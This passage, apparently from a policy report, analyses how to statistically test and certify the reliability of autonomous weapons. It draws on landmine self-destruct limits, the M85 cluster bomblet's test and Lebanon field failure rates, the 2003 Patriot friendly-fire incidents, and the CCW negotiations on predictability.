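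The tolerable false alarm rate depends on what is nearby, so a single limit would suit few weapons, but reviewers can set one for a particular use by working backwards from the harm they want to avoid. Suppose they accept at most a 5 per cent chance that an operation will attack any civilian emitter. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, since there is no legal figure. If false alarms are independent and occur at rate *f*, the chance of at least one among *C* civilian emitters is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*C*. With five emitters, the false alarm rate can be about 1 per cent. With 200, it can be only about 0.026 per cent, which is about 40 times stricter. At the munition's actual rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one wrong attack among 200 emitters is 87 per cent.

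### The number of clean trials

Reviewers then need to know how much testing would support the threshold they have chosen. The simplest case is a test with no failures. Each trial exposes the munition to one civilian emitter, and the munition fails if it classifies that emitter as a military radar.

Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers want a result that would be unlikely if the failure rate were as high as *p*, and "unlikely" conventionally means a chance of 5 per cent or less. They therefore need

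(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the smallest adequate number of trials:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

The formula gives 299 trials for a failure rate of 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. Dividing three by the failure rate gives roughly the same numbers, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many trials.

Engineers describe 299 trials without a failure as supporting a failure rate below 1 per cent "at 95 per cent confidence". This means that if the true rate were 1 per cent or higher, a munition would get through all 299 trials no more than 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this munition's failure rate is below 1 per cent.

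The true error rates in the example could be worse than the test results. The system wrongly attacked one of 100 civilian emitters, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as 4.7 per cent. At that rate, the operation would produce about nine wrong attacks instead of two. The true detection rate could likewise be about 90 per cent instead of 95.

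If one trial ends in failure, the number of trials needed to support a failure rate below 1 per cent rises to 473. The testers should decide in advance how many failures to allow, because if they kept testing until the figures looked good, they would pass too many bad munitions. If engineers correct the software after a failure, the testers should start counting again, because they are now testing a new version.

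Under the illustrative 5 per cent limit for an operation, reviewers need about 58 clean trials for every civilian emitter in the area. An area with five emitters requires 293 trials, and one with 200 emitters requires 11,681. A state that can pay for only 300 trials could still approve the munition for areas with five civilian emitters or fewer.

Backstrom and Henderson recommend much the same solution when the necessary tests cost too much: limit the approved uses until field experience provides enough confidence. They warn that simply cutting the number of tests to fit the budget may produce misleading conclusions. But a smaller set of tests misleads only if someone reports it as meeting the original standard. For example, 59 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 5 per cent, which may be good enough for a weapon used far from civilians.

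### Independence and distribution shift

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers have ten models of civilian radar and fly the munition past them 299 times in total. If the munition's response depends only on the model, repeating a flight past the same model provides almost no new information. The test then amounts to ten trials, and ten clean trials support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 26 per cent.

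The formula also assumes that the trials are representative, meaning that testers draw them from the same mix of conditions that the munition will meet in use. If the mix differs, which is called distribution shift, the calculated limit may be wrong. Suppose the munition mistakes one in 1,000 airport and weather radars for a military radar, but one in ten of a certain kind of ship's radar. If testers work inland and include no ships, the munition has about a 74 per cent chance of passing 299 trials. If it passes, they will report that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. Near a port with 50 of these ships, it would make five wrong attacks on average.

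The 299-trial rule works however many possible inputs a system has, just as a pollster doesn't have to interview a whole country. The difficulty is drawing a fair sample of the conditions in a war that has not yet happened. A US Air Force report that Backstrom and Henderson quote considered all but fairly trivial uses of highly autonomous systems impossible to certify with the methods of the time, because testing can cover only a tiny fraction of their possible inputs. As a statistical argument, this is too pessimistic, since a tiny fraction is enough if the sample is fair.

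Land warfare makes sampling especially hard. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the variations in input on land as practically infinite, and cites critics who say that the large operational datasets needed to train reliable systems often do not exist. If testers cover the main conditions separately, they need 1,196 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 per cent in each of four settings. Ten conditions that can each take two values, such as rain or no rain, produce 1,024 combinations, and testing every combination to the same standard would take more than 300,000 trials.

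Combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the manual, reduces this burden by choosing cases that each cover many interactions at once. For the ten conditions, six well-chosen combinations include every pair of values. This is an efficient way to find a fault that appears only when two conditions occur together, such as rain and proximity to the coast. But six cases provide very little information about how often failures occur.

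A test can also be unrepresentative because the developers have already seen the test data. To prevent this, the manual requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that the testers withhold from the developers. The set must include new kinds of examples, to measure how the model performs when conditions change. For the munition, the testers could hold back recordings of several civilian radar models that its software has never encountered.

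Testers must also use the right version of the software. Training can produce a different model each time, even from the same data, and compressing a model to fit on a munition's small computer may change it. The manual therefore requires testers to consider both effects. Ideally, they would run their 299 trials on the compressed version that the armed forces will use.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

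An enemy can also make a munition fail more often than its test results would indicate. The formula applies to surroundings drawn at random, but an enemy looks for inputs that make the munition fail. Suppose only one civilian signal in 10,000 fools the munition. It then has about a 97 per cent chance of passing all 299 trials. An enemy who finds that signal can transmit it repeatedly from wherever a wasted or misdirected attack would be most useful, and the munition may fail every time.

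Running more random trials would not show how the weapon performs against an opponent who studies it, so testers have to imitate that opponent. The manual requires realistic tests of survivability and lethality to include attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, and evasion, in which someone disguises an input. Engineers learn from a successful attack what to repair, and reviewers learn what to restrict. If the attacks fail, reviewers know only that this team did not find a weakness in the time it had. They should therefore report such results separately from the failure rate and describe what the team knew and which methods it tried.

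### What testing can establish about software

NASA's Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the limits of testing when software must have an extremely low failure rate. They point out that software doesn't wear out as hardware does. A fault is present from the start and causes an error only when some input triggers it. The "failure rate" of software is therefore how often its surroundings supply such an input, which is why it matters that trials represent those surroundings.

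Butler and Finelli used a standard of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. A team that tested a single copy until it failed would need more than 1.1 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure would be too little evidence for a firm estimate.

They also found that two common shortcuts do not help enough. One is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment they analysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

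The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A munition with two neural networks could have the same weakness. If engineers train both on recordings that include no ships' radars, both may misclassify the same ship.

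This argument still allows target recognition to be tested to a useful standard. Butler and Finelli object to claims about extremely low failure rates but accept that experiments can measure higher ones. Tests could therefore check a limit of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent per civilian emitter. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, writes in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

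The objection becomes serious for systems that classify very large numbers of objects. An official American panel on the Patriot air-defence system, quoted by Backstrom and Henderson, warned that with millions of observations, even very unlikely failures could lead to attacks on friendly forces. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

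Running the trials may not take long. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system to their one-in-a-billion standard would take only 16 days if the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because aircraft controls process ten or more inputs a second. A munition's signal classifier may be closer to the slow system. At a tenth of a second each, it could process 2,995 recordings in about five minutes. The hard part is obtaining 2,995 independent recordings that represent the places where the munition will fly.

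### What simulation can add

Simulation lets testers try conditions that are too rare, expensive or dangerous to stage. They can put the munition near a crowded port, jam its navigation and add a decoy without risking a ship. The manual requires test plans to include simulation to help cover infrequent and dangerous conditions. Ten thousand simulated trials without a failure would support the claim that the failure rate in the simulator is below 0.03 per cent.

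That figure applies to real signals only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes the munition to fail. Engineers can simulate known ship radars, but not a type that nobody has recorded. A 2008 American study, cited by Backstrom and Henderson, found that automatic target recognition had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable on real data, which it attributed to "unrealistic controlled data". Target recognition has changed a great deal since then, so the finding is weak evidence of how well current systems perform. But even a better classifier can fail on something that the simulator omits.

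The Department of Defense requires that every simulation supporting its decisions be checked and accredited for a specific use. To check the munition's simulator, testers could run the same scenarios live and in simulation and compare the results. But 59 live trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, so they cannot confirm a simulated rate of 0.03 per cent. A close match is a reason to trust the simulator's general behaviour, but not its estimate of very rare failures.

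Simulation is probably most useful for deciding where to hold live trials. If simulated munitions often fail near ships, the testers can hold live trials near real ships. They still need a separate set of trials drawn from normal conditions, because the failure rate in deliberately difficult cases will be higher than the average.

### Formal proof and earlier evidence

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program satisfies a written specification for every input the proof covers. Engineers might prove that the munition's software never permits a dive when the recorded position is outside the approved area or the time limit has passed. Where this works, it provides assurance about the software that no number of flights could, because flights test only a sample of the possible inputs.

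However, the proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If an enemy falsifies the satellite navigation signal, the software may process the signal correctly and still calculate that the munition is inside the area when it is actually over a town. A specification for target recognition is also much harder to write. "Never attack a civilian radar" is easy to say, but engineers would need a mathematical description of all the signals that civilian radars produce. Proof therefore suits the first row of the table of functions better than the second.

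Engineers can combine the two approaches through runtime assurance, which the Department of Defense lists among its recommended methods. A small, separate program monitors the complex one and can stop it at a fixed limit. The monitor might cancel any dive outside the boundary, whatever the neural network's output. Engineers may then be able to prove that the monitor works, even if they can prove little about the network.

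Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new trials needed. If the previous version of the munition passed 200 trials and the reviewers count half of them, they would need 199 more clean trials to reach 299. Justifying that fraction is difficult. A new casing probably doesn't affect how the software recognises signals, so the reviewers might count nearly all the earlier trials. If engineers have retrained the network, the reviewers might reasonably count none.

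Backstrom and Henderson suggest gathering more evidence by using the weapon for a time in a mode where a person has to approve every attack. The munition selects a target, the operator decides whether to strike it, and analysts later check both the selection and the decision. Over time, this could provide enough cases from real operations to estimate the failure rate, with less risk to civilians. It also exposes the munition to a real enemy, unlike trials on a test range. But the analysts need independent evidence of what each emitter was, because an operator who routinely accepts the munition's selections will make it look better than it is. Conditions may also change before the armed forces remove the operator, which could make the estimate less reliable.

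### Reporting the uncertainty

A report that gives only "99 per cent accurate" leaves out most of what a lawyer needs. A useful report on the munition might state that one version of the software made no wrong attacks in 300 trials, each on a different civilian transmitter, in dry weather and without jamming. These results would support a false alarm rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence in those conditions. The report would also list what the testers did not test, such as ships' radars and decoys.

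The reviewers then have to combine this rate with the number of civilian emitters in the area, which the test does not measure. If there are five, a 1 per cent false alarm rate gives the operation about a 5 per cent chance of attacking at least one of them. If intelligence officers have missed ten more, the chance is 14 per cent. The number of emitters may be less certain than anything the engineers measured, so the report should state who counted them and when.

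Backstrom and Henderson suggest a set of equations for such quantities, including the weapon's reliability, the risk to civilians and the expected military advantage. This would force reviewers to state their assumptions, but a single result could hide a weak estimate among several strong ones. Like Alexy's formula, the equations could also let military advantage outweigh the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

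A claims-based approach, such as the one Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose for American military AI, keeps the evidence for each claim separate. For the munition, the main claim might be that an operation in the approved area has at most a 5 per cent chance of attacking a civilian emitter. A proof and jamming trials would support the claim that the munition stays inside the area. An intelligence survey would support the claim that there are no more than five civilian emitters there, and 299 trials without a false alarm would support the claim that the false alarm rate is below 1 per cent. If a new shipping route opens, the reviewers can see that the survey is out of date.

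The people who launch the munition also have to understand these limits. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict a system's actions, including outside the conditions it was designed for, but does not prescribe a score. To check whether a crew's forecasts are calibrated, testers could describe a series of scenarios, ask how likely the munition is to attack each emitter, and compare the answers with what it does. If the forecasts are poor, the reviewers could require more training or approve the munition only for simpler surroundings.

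## Numerical limits for mines and cluster munitions, and how tested weapons behaved in the field

No rule limits how many wrong attacks an autonomous weapon may make, but in 1996 states set maximum failure rates for some landmines, and in 2007 and 2008 they argued over one for cluster munitions. That argument centred on an Israeli bomblet that had performed well in tests before Israel fired it into Lebanon. The American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, is closer to an autonomous weapon, and its performance in tests and in war can also be compared.

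### Landmines that disable themselves

An army that scatters landmines from shells, rockets or aircraft knows only roughly where they land, and they can kill civilians long after the fighting has moved on. The CCW's protocol on mines therefore limits how long scattered anti-personnel mines may stay dangerous. The Technical Annex to the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) contains two limits:

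- No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it for good when an essential part, such as a battery, runs down. With both features, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function after 120 days.

For every 1,000 mines activated, the limits allow up to 100 to survive the first month, but no more than one to still work after four months. If the self-destruct feature only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable at least 99 of the 100 remaining mines. Engineers have to test the two features together, because one manufacturing fault might affect both.

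The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside fenced and monitored areas. The protocol sets no numerical limit for scattered anti-vehicle mines and requires such features only "to the extent feasible". States could also postpone compliance for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. The Dutch Treaty Database lists a declaration that Belarus made under this clause in 2004.

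Testers can check both limits by laying mines, waiting and counting failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the mines meet the limits, they need 29 mines without a failure for the first limit and 2,995 for the second. They can test all the mines at the same time, so even the larger test takes only four months. However, a mine with a dead battery counts as a pass because it no longer functions as a mine, even though it still contains explosive that someone has to remove.

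Nobody outside the state verifies the results. The parties submit annual reports, which may cover the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and meet once a year to discuss them. They undertake to consult each other if a problem arises. The protocol provides for no inspectors, sets no standard test and does not require anyone to publish data.

The annex also requires every anti-personnel mine to produce a metal detector signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron. This is much easier to check than a failure rate of one in 1,000, which can't be measured with even a hundred mines. Testing whether a mine meets the signal requirement takes only that mine and a common detector. The annex's limits now matter mainly for states outside the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

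### The M85 bomblet in tests

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Those that fail to explode, called duds, can kill anyone who disturbs them later. In the negotiations of 2007 and 2008, several states proposed banning only cluster munitions whose dud rate exceeded a set limit, usually 1 per cent.

The M85, made by Israel Military Industries (IMI), was the leading example of a bomblet that might meet this limit. King, Dullum and Østern describe how it works in *M85* (2007). One artillery shell carries 49 bomblets of about 300 grams each. The shell's spin and a ribbon that unfurls in flight arm the bomblet, which should then explode on impact. If it doesn't, a burning delay should set it off a few seconds later.

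Claims about the bomblets' reliability varied, partly because people counted different things. IMI claimed a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which leaves out duds that had not armed. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74 per cent would fail, a figure from factory acceptance tests. In April of that year a British minister gave Parliament a "proven maximum" of 2 per cent for the shell (Hansard, *HC Deb 29 April 2003 vol 404 cc314-5W*). When the British army tested its shells in Norway in 2005, 2.3 per cent of the bomblets failed. The Ministry of Defence combined this result with the 0.74 per cent and announced a rate of 1.9 per cent.

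Norway tested its own stock in 2006, firing 192 shells at a field of sand and gravel where sensors recorded each explosion. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 104 (1.11 per cent) failed to explode. The test was large and careful compared with others of its kind, and the failure rate was close to the proposed limit.

### The M85 in Lebanon

Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006. It did not release data on how many it had fired or where, so King and colleagues had to work out the failure rate from what was left on the ground.

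The researchers confirmed 19 places where M85s had landed and examined six in detail. At four of these, a trained team from Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation, searched the surface and the soil to a depth of 20 centimetres. The team photographed each dud, partly because Israel had also used a similar bomblet without a self-destruct feature. To estimate how many bomblets had fallen, the researchers looked for empty shells, craters and the units that drop off the back of a shell when it opens. They counted 49 bomblets for each shell they could identify.

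Three sites had enough evidence for a firm figure:

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The three sites together had at least 42 duds. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, these eight shells would have left about four.

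The researchers left out shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened, because they wanted to measure the dud rate of bomblets from shells that had worked properly. At the third site, three of the excluded shells left another 43 duds. Including those shells would raise the site's dud rate to 25 per cent, which is a better measure of the danger to the people living there.

The sample has a bias in the other direction. Clearance crews reported only places where they had found duds, so a shell that left none would not have been counted. This bias can't explain the whole difference between the tests and the war. If the true rate were 1 per cent, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds, as the shell at the third site did. The evidence against a rate of 1 per cent is much stronger than the evidence for 10 per cent. Three sites are too few to establish an average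 for the whole country, and King and colleagues did not set out to calculate one. At another M85 site, the clearance organisation Mines Advisory Group estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent after a brief visit, and expected a full search to find more.

Norwegian People's Aid was also campaigning for a ban, and the Norwegian government paid for the study. But one of the three researchers was the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment, which had helped to test the country's M85s. The report explains how the team reached its figures, so a critic with Israel's firing records could check them.

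### Why the tests misled

Nearly every armed bomblet exploded on impact with the hard gravel, so the self-destruct feature was needed for only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets tested. It worked 26 times and failed nine times. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11. The low failure rate was therefore due mostly to the hard ground, although governments cited the self-destruct feature as the reason to trust the bomblet.

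The feature also shared parts with the main fuze, including the detonator, and neither could work unless the bomblet armed fully. King and colleagues count at least 20 things that could go wrong before either could function. In the Norwegian tests, about one dud in ten was armed, compared with about half of those examined in Lebanon, where both mechanisms had failed.

The choice of gun probably mattered as well. A larger propellant charge makes a shell spin faster, which can damage the bomblets as they leave it. In Norway, 0.92 per cent of the bomblets failed with the smaller charge and 1.47 per cent with the larger one. Israel and Britain have longer guns that can fire an even larger charge than the Norwegian guns could. Nobody outside Israel knows which charge its crews used in Lebanon.

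In Lebanon the ground was mostly hard, the climate was good and professional gun crews worked under little pressure, so mud and bad weather do not explain the gap between test and field results. King and colleagues expect worse results elsewhere. They do not isolate a single cause for the gap. The testers could not have corrected their figure by adding a fixed margin, because they did not know what they had left out.

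Ove Dullum, the defence scientist among the three researchers, said Norway did not test in conditions closer to war because doing so regularly would leave the country with a large problem of unexploded bomblets. He was answering a question at a meeting of experts that the ICRC held in Montreux in April 2007, which Borrie (2009) describes in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations.

### How the manufacturer and the users replied

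IMI still claimed a dud rate below 1 per cent, according to *IDF to halt use of US cluster bombs*, a Reuters report carried by Ynetnews. Israeli officials disputed a United Nations estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the bomblets fired into Lebanon had failed, and put the rate below 15 per cent. They blamed old American bomblets and said Israel was switching to the M85. King and colleagues agree that the M85 did better than the American types, but can't say how much of the difference was due to its self-destruct feature.

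Switzerland also defended its M85s. At Montreux, a representative of its arms procurement agency eventually said it trusted them because they had been assembled in Switzerland. This is a weak answer, because Swiss assembly would do little to prevent most of the causes of failure that King and colleagues identify, such as damage as the bomblets leave the shell.

As late as 1 May 2008, DefenceTalk's *Use of Cluster Bombs* (2008) listed the M85 among the weapons that Britain's Ministry of Defence was retaining. The government did not class it as a "dumb" munition because it had a self-destruct feature. Four weeks later the prime minister announced the withdrawal of all British cluster munitions, as Cooke (2008) told a parliamentary committee in *Further memorandum from Head, Parliamentary Relations Team, Foreign and Commonwealth Office*.

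A low advertised failure rate can also change how soldiers use a weapon. After investigating the war in Iraq, Human Rights Watch concluded that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces into taking less care with the M85. They fired 102,802 of the bomblets there, mostly around Basra. At the assumed failure rate of 0.74 per cent, this would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked in the area remembered two to four per shell, which would mean 4,000 to 8,000 in total. His recollection is much weaker evidence than the searches in Lebanon, but it also suggests that more bomblets failed than the assumed rate predicted.

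### Design criteria instead of a percentage

States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. It bans cluster munitions as a class and has no maximum failure rate. Under Article 2(2)(c), a munition falls outside the ban only if it has all of these characteristics:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
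- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 fails on the first two counts alone, whatever its dud rate.

In 2007, Germany proposed a draft that would have banned munitions with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1 per cent or more, counting only armed duds. If only one dud in ten is armed, as in the Norwegian tests, a munition could meet that limit while almost 10 per cent of its bomblets failed. Unarmed duds can also explode. Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85s into cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport, and 18 exploded.

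Critics of a percentage limit objected more generally that nobody could verify compliance. States and manufacturers seldom publish their test data, and they test in different ways. Even an honest test on gravel would not have revealed what happened in Lebanon. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster munitions*, the M85 study ended the argument for a technological solution. By then, the states that wanted exceptions had to justify them.

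Even a low failure rate leaves many unexploded bomblets when enough are fired. The United Nations mine-action office in Lebanon cited estimates that Israel had fired about four million bomblets of all types. If 1 per cent of them had failed, 40,000 would have been left unexploded. A limit on the failure rate also does not protect civilians who are in the area when the bomblets explode as intended.

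The design criteria address some of these problems by limiting harm without predicting a failure rate. A munition with nine submunitions can leave at most nine duds, whatever the failure rate. An inspector can count the submunitions, weigh them and look for the electronic features without a firing range.

Some bomblets fail much more often than others, so a limit on the failure rate would have banned the worst of them and might have attracted military powers that rejected a full ban. The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, an introduction to the treaty, notes that states defending these weapons still argue for a limit such as 1 per cent. Their argument would be stronger if they had also offered a common test and let outsiders watch it.

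The third criterion is the most relevant to autonomous weapons. The convention permits sensor-fuzed weapons, whose submunitions search an area for a target such as a tank and attack it. It requires them to be designed for that task but sets no minimum rate for choosing targets correctly. King and colleagues point out that live tests large enough to establish a low failure rate would be prohibitively expensive for such weapons. The negotiators avoided an unreliable numerical limit on duds, but they left the accuracy of target selection to each state's own weapons review.

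Lithuania has since withdrawn from the convention, citing advances in the technology. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) then accompanied a new edition of the M85 study. The organisation denies that any manufacturer can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. Manufacturers meanwhile now claim lower rates than before. B92 reports a claimed rate of 0.01 per cent for a newer Israeli type. Supporting that figure would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

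### The American 1 per cent policy

The United States did not join the convention and set a percentage limit instead. Under a policy that Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed in June 2008, American forces could, after 2018, use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded across the range of intended conditions. Like the German draft, the policy left out submunitions that failed to arm. But its conditions were stricter than the Norwegian test on gravel, because they included soft ground and vegetation if American forces meant to fight there.

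Much of the existing stock could not meet the limit. More than 60 per cent of the cluster munitions that the United States stores in Israel for emergencies had failed more than 1 per cent of the time in tests, according to a 2008 State Department cable quoted in the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

The Pentagon had ten years to replace its old cluster munitions but failed to do so. In November 2017, a year before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan dropped it and let the forces keep their existing stocks until they had enough safer replacements. Commanders may use the old munitions in the meantime. New purchases must still meet the 1 per cent limit or have features that make duds less dangerous. This policy appears to remain in force.

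In 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine old artillery shells with bomblets that have no self-destruct feature. The Pentagon said that no more than 2.35 per cent of the bomblets would fail. Norwegian People's Aid, in *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, puts the realistic rate at 20 per cent or more, based on its clearance work in Iraq and Lebanon. These two rates differ by about as much as the two rates for the M85.

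The 1 per cent limit was clear enough for officials to know which weapons failed it. The government that had set the limit could also withdraw it, and did so when compliance would have meant giving up weapons it wanted.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot uses radar to detect aircraft and missiles. Its computers classify each object and show it as an icon on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains. The computers also identify friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals with them. During the invasion of Iraq, the system worked largely automatically. The operators could intervene, but the army had trained them to trust the software.

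Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents in March and April 2003, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and the other as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response, though nobody was hurt.

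The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, investigated the Patriot's performance and found that it had done very well in its assigned role. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. But two of its eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent, which the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

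The software was built for heavy missile attacks, in which most fast-moving objects would be hostile. In Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The two wrong attacks amount to about one per 20,000 flights, a rate that would look excellent in a test report. To support a rate that low in advance, testers would have needed about 60,000 independent friendly flights without an error.

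A range test of whether the Patriot can hit a missile does not reproduce this setting. Evaluating a whole battalion takes simulators that present realistic numbers of targets, with friendly aircraft among them. Training was also skewed toward missiles. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track other aircraft.

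The board identified three shortfalls:

- The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly.
- Patriot batteries received too little information from other radars and aircraft, and could be "very much alone".
- The operating rules, displays and software did not suit the conditions in Iraq.

The first of these problems had already appeared in many training exercises, where the identification system performed badly. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. More trials would not have helped, because the armed forces already had evidence of the fault and went to war without fixing it.

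The board recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, connecting the batteries better and giving operators more control. By December 2004, the U.S. Army (2004) had reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the changes helped, because the board's full report is classified.

The incidents also show a weakness in current American policy. Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior approval if they engage only objects, and a Patriot battery protecting a base against missiles seems to qualify. But the exemption depends on the system classifying its targets correctly, and the three people who died were in aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles.

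### Where a numerical limit can work

The mine limits are workable because they concern only one kind of failure, a mine that still functions after 120 days, which testers can easily define and count. The mine's battery runs down regardless of what the enemy does or who is nearby, although heat, cold and age may affect it.

The M85 also had only one type of failure to count, but this was not enough to make a numerical limit reliable. Whether a bomblet exploded depended on the gun, the charge, the ground and the age of its parts, and the tests covered only a few combinations of these. A numerical limit therefore also requires testers to reproduce the main causes of failure, or at least to state which ones they left out.

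Some functions of an autonomous weapon resemble the mine's timer because each failure is a single event that testers can count. A numerical limit could cover how often a munition keeps flying after its permitted time or leaves its permitted area, though the tests would have to include jamming, which could affect navigation. Target recognition is more like the Patriot's problem, so a number makes sense only together with the context of use. If the number turns out to be wrong, design limits such as a maximum number of strikes can contain the harm.

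Checking any limit also requires someone to count after the weapon has been used. King and colleagues could do this because duds stay on the ground and every shell holds 49 bomblets. A munition that attacks radars leaves less evidence. Investigators may discover that it struck an airport, but they won't know how many other civilian radars it correctly ignored unless it transmitted a record of them before it exploded.

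Armed forces do not always examine the evidence of how their weapons behaved in the field, even when it is available. In July 2003 a member of Parliament asked what reviews the Ministry of Defence had made of civilian casualties from unexploded submunitions in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan. The minister replied that it had made none, in an answer reproduced in Article 36's *Out of Balance* (2011).

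## How states negotiated the word predictable in Geneva

In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed on failure rates for landmines. In their talks on autonomous weapons under the same convention, they have not agreed on any numerical standard for predictability. They have argued over whether to require predictability, which adverb should qualify it, and whether the requirement should be legally binding.

### From expert meetings to a rolling text

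Participants in the informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 could discuss predictability but not adopt rules on it, so nobody had to answer Wallach's request for a definition.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, none of which mentions predictability. Principle (e), on legal review, closely follows Article 36. Although it uses the mandatory "must", it applies in accordance with each state's existing obligations, so it added no duty for states outside Additional Protocol I.

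The GGE's report from the same year came closer to the subject. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript made by speech-recognition software, records Russia's delegate reading a passage from the report aloud in September 2026. Under that passage, states must consider the risk of civilian casualties when they design, test and deploy these weapons, which is a much lighter duty than keeping that risk below a set level. They should also consider other risks "as appropriate", including unintended engagements and loss of control.

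In 2023, the GGE agreed on another report, under which states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Such limits make a weapon's effects easier to foresee, but the report did not require states to show that they could foresee them.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, then drafted a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks. In a speech that the Government of the Netherlands published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he called the text his "best guess" at a set of elements. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions dated 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. Both called for systems to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable".

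These drafts were not legally binding. The GGE's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the phrase could have ended up in a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines.

### The December 2025 text

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains none of the four terms, but it would ban the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. It also recommends that states ensure the people responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the targets, duration, area and number of engagements.

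The change in wording was smaller than it looks, and mainly removed a demand for evidence about the machine. The December text still covered operational predictability, partly through a ban, because a commander anticipates effects before a particular attack. "Predictable" describes the system itself, and reviewers can ask about that years before any attack.

Another recommendation is that states should ensure a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through "real-time machine learning". This would stop a munition from enlarging its search area, but perhaps not from changing what it recognises as a tank.

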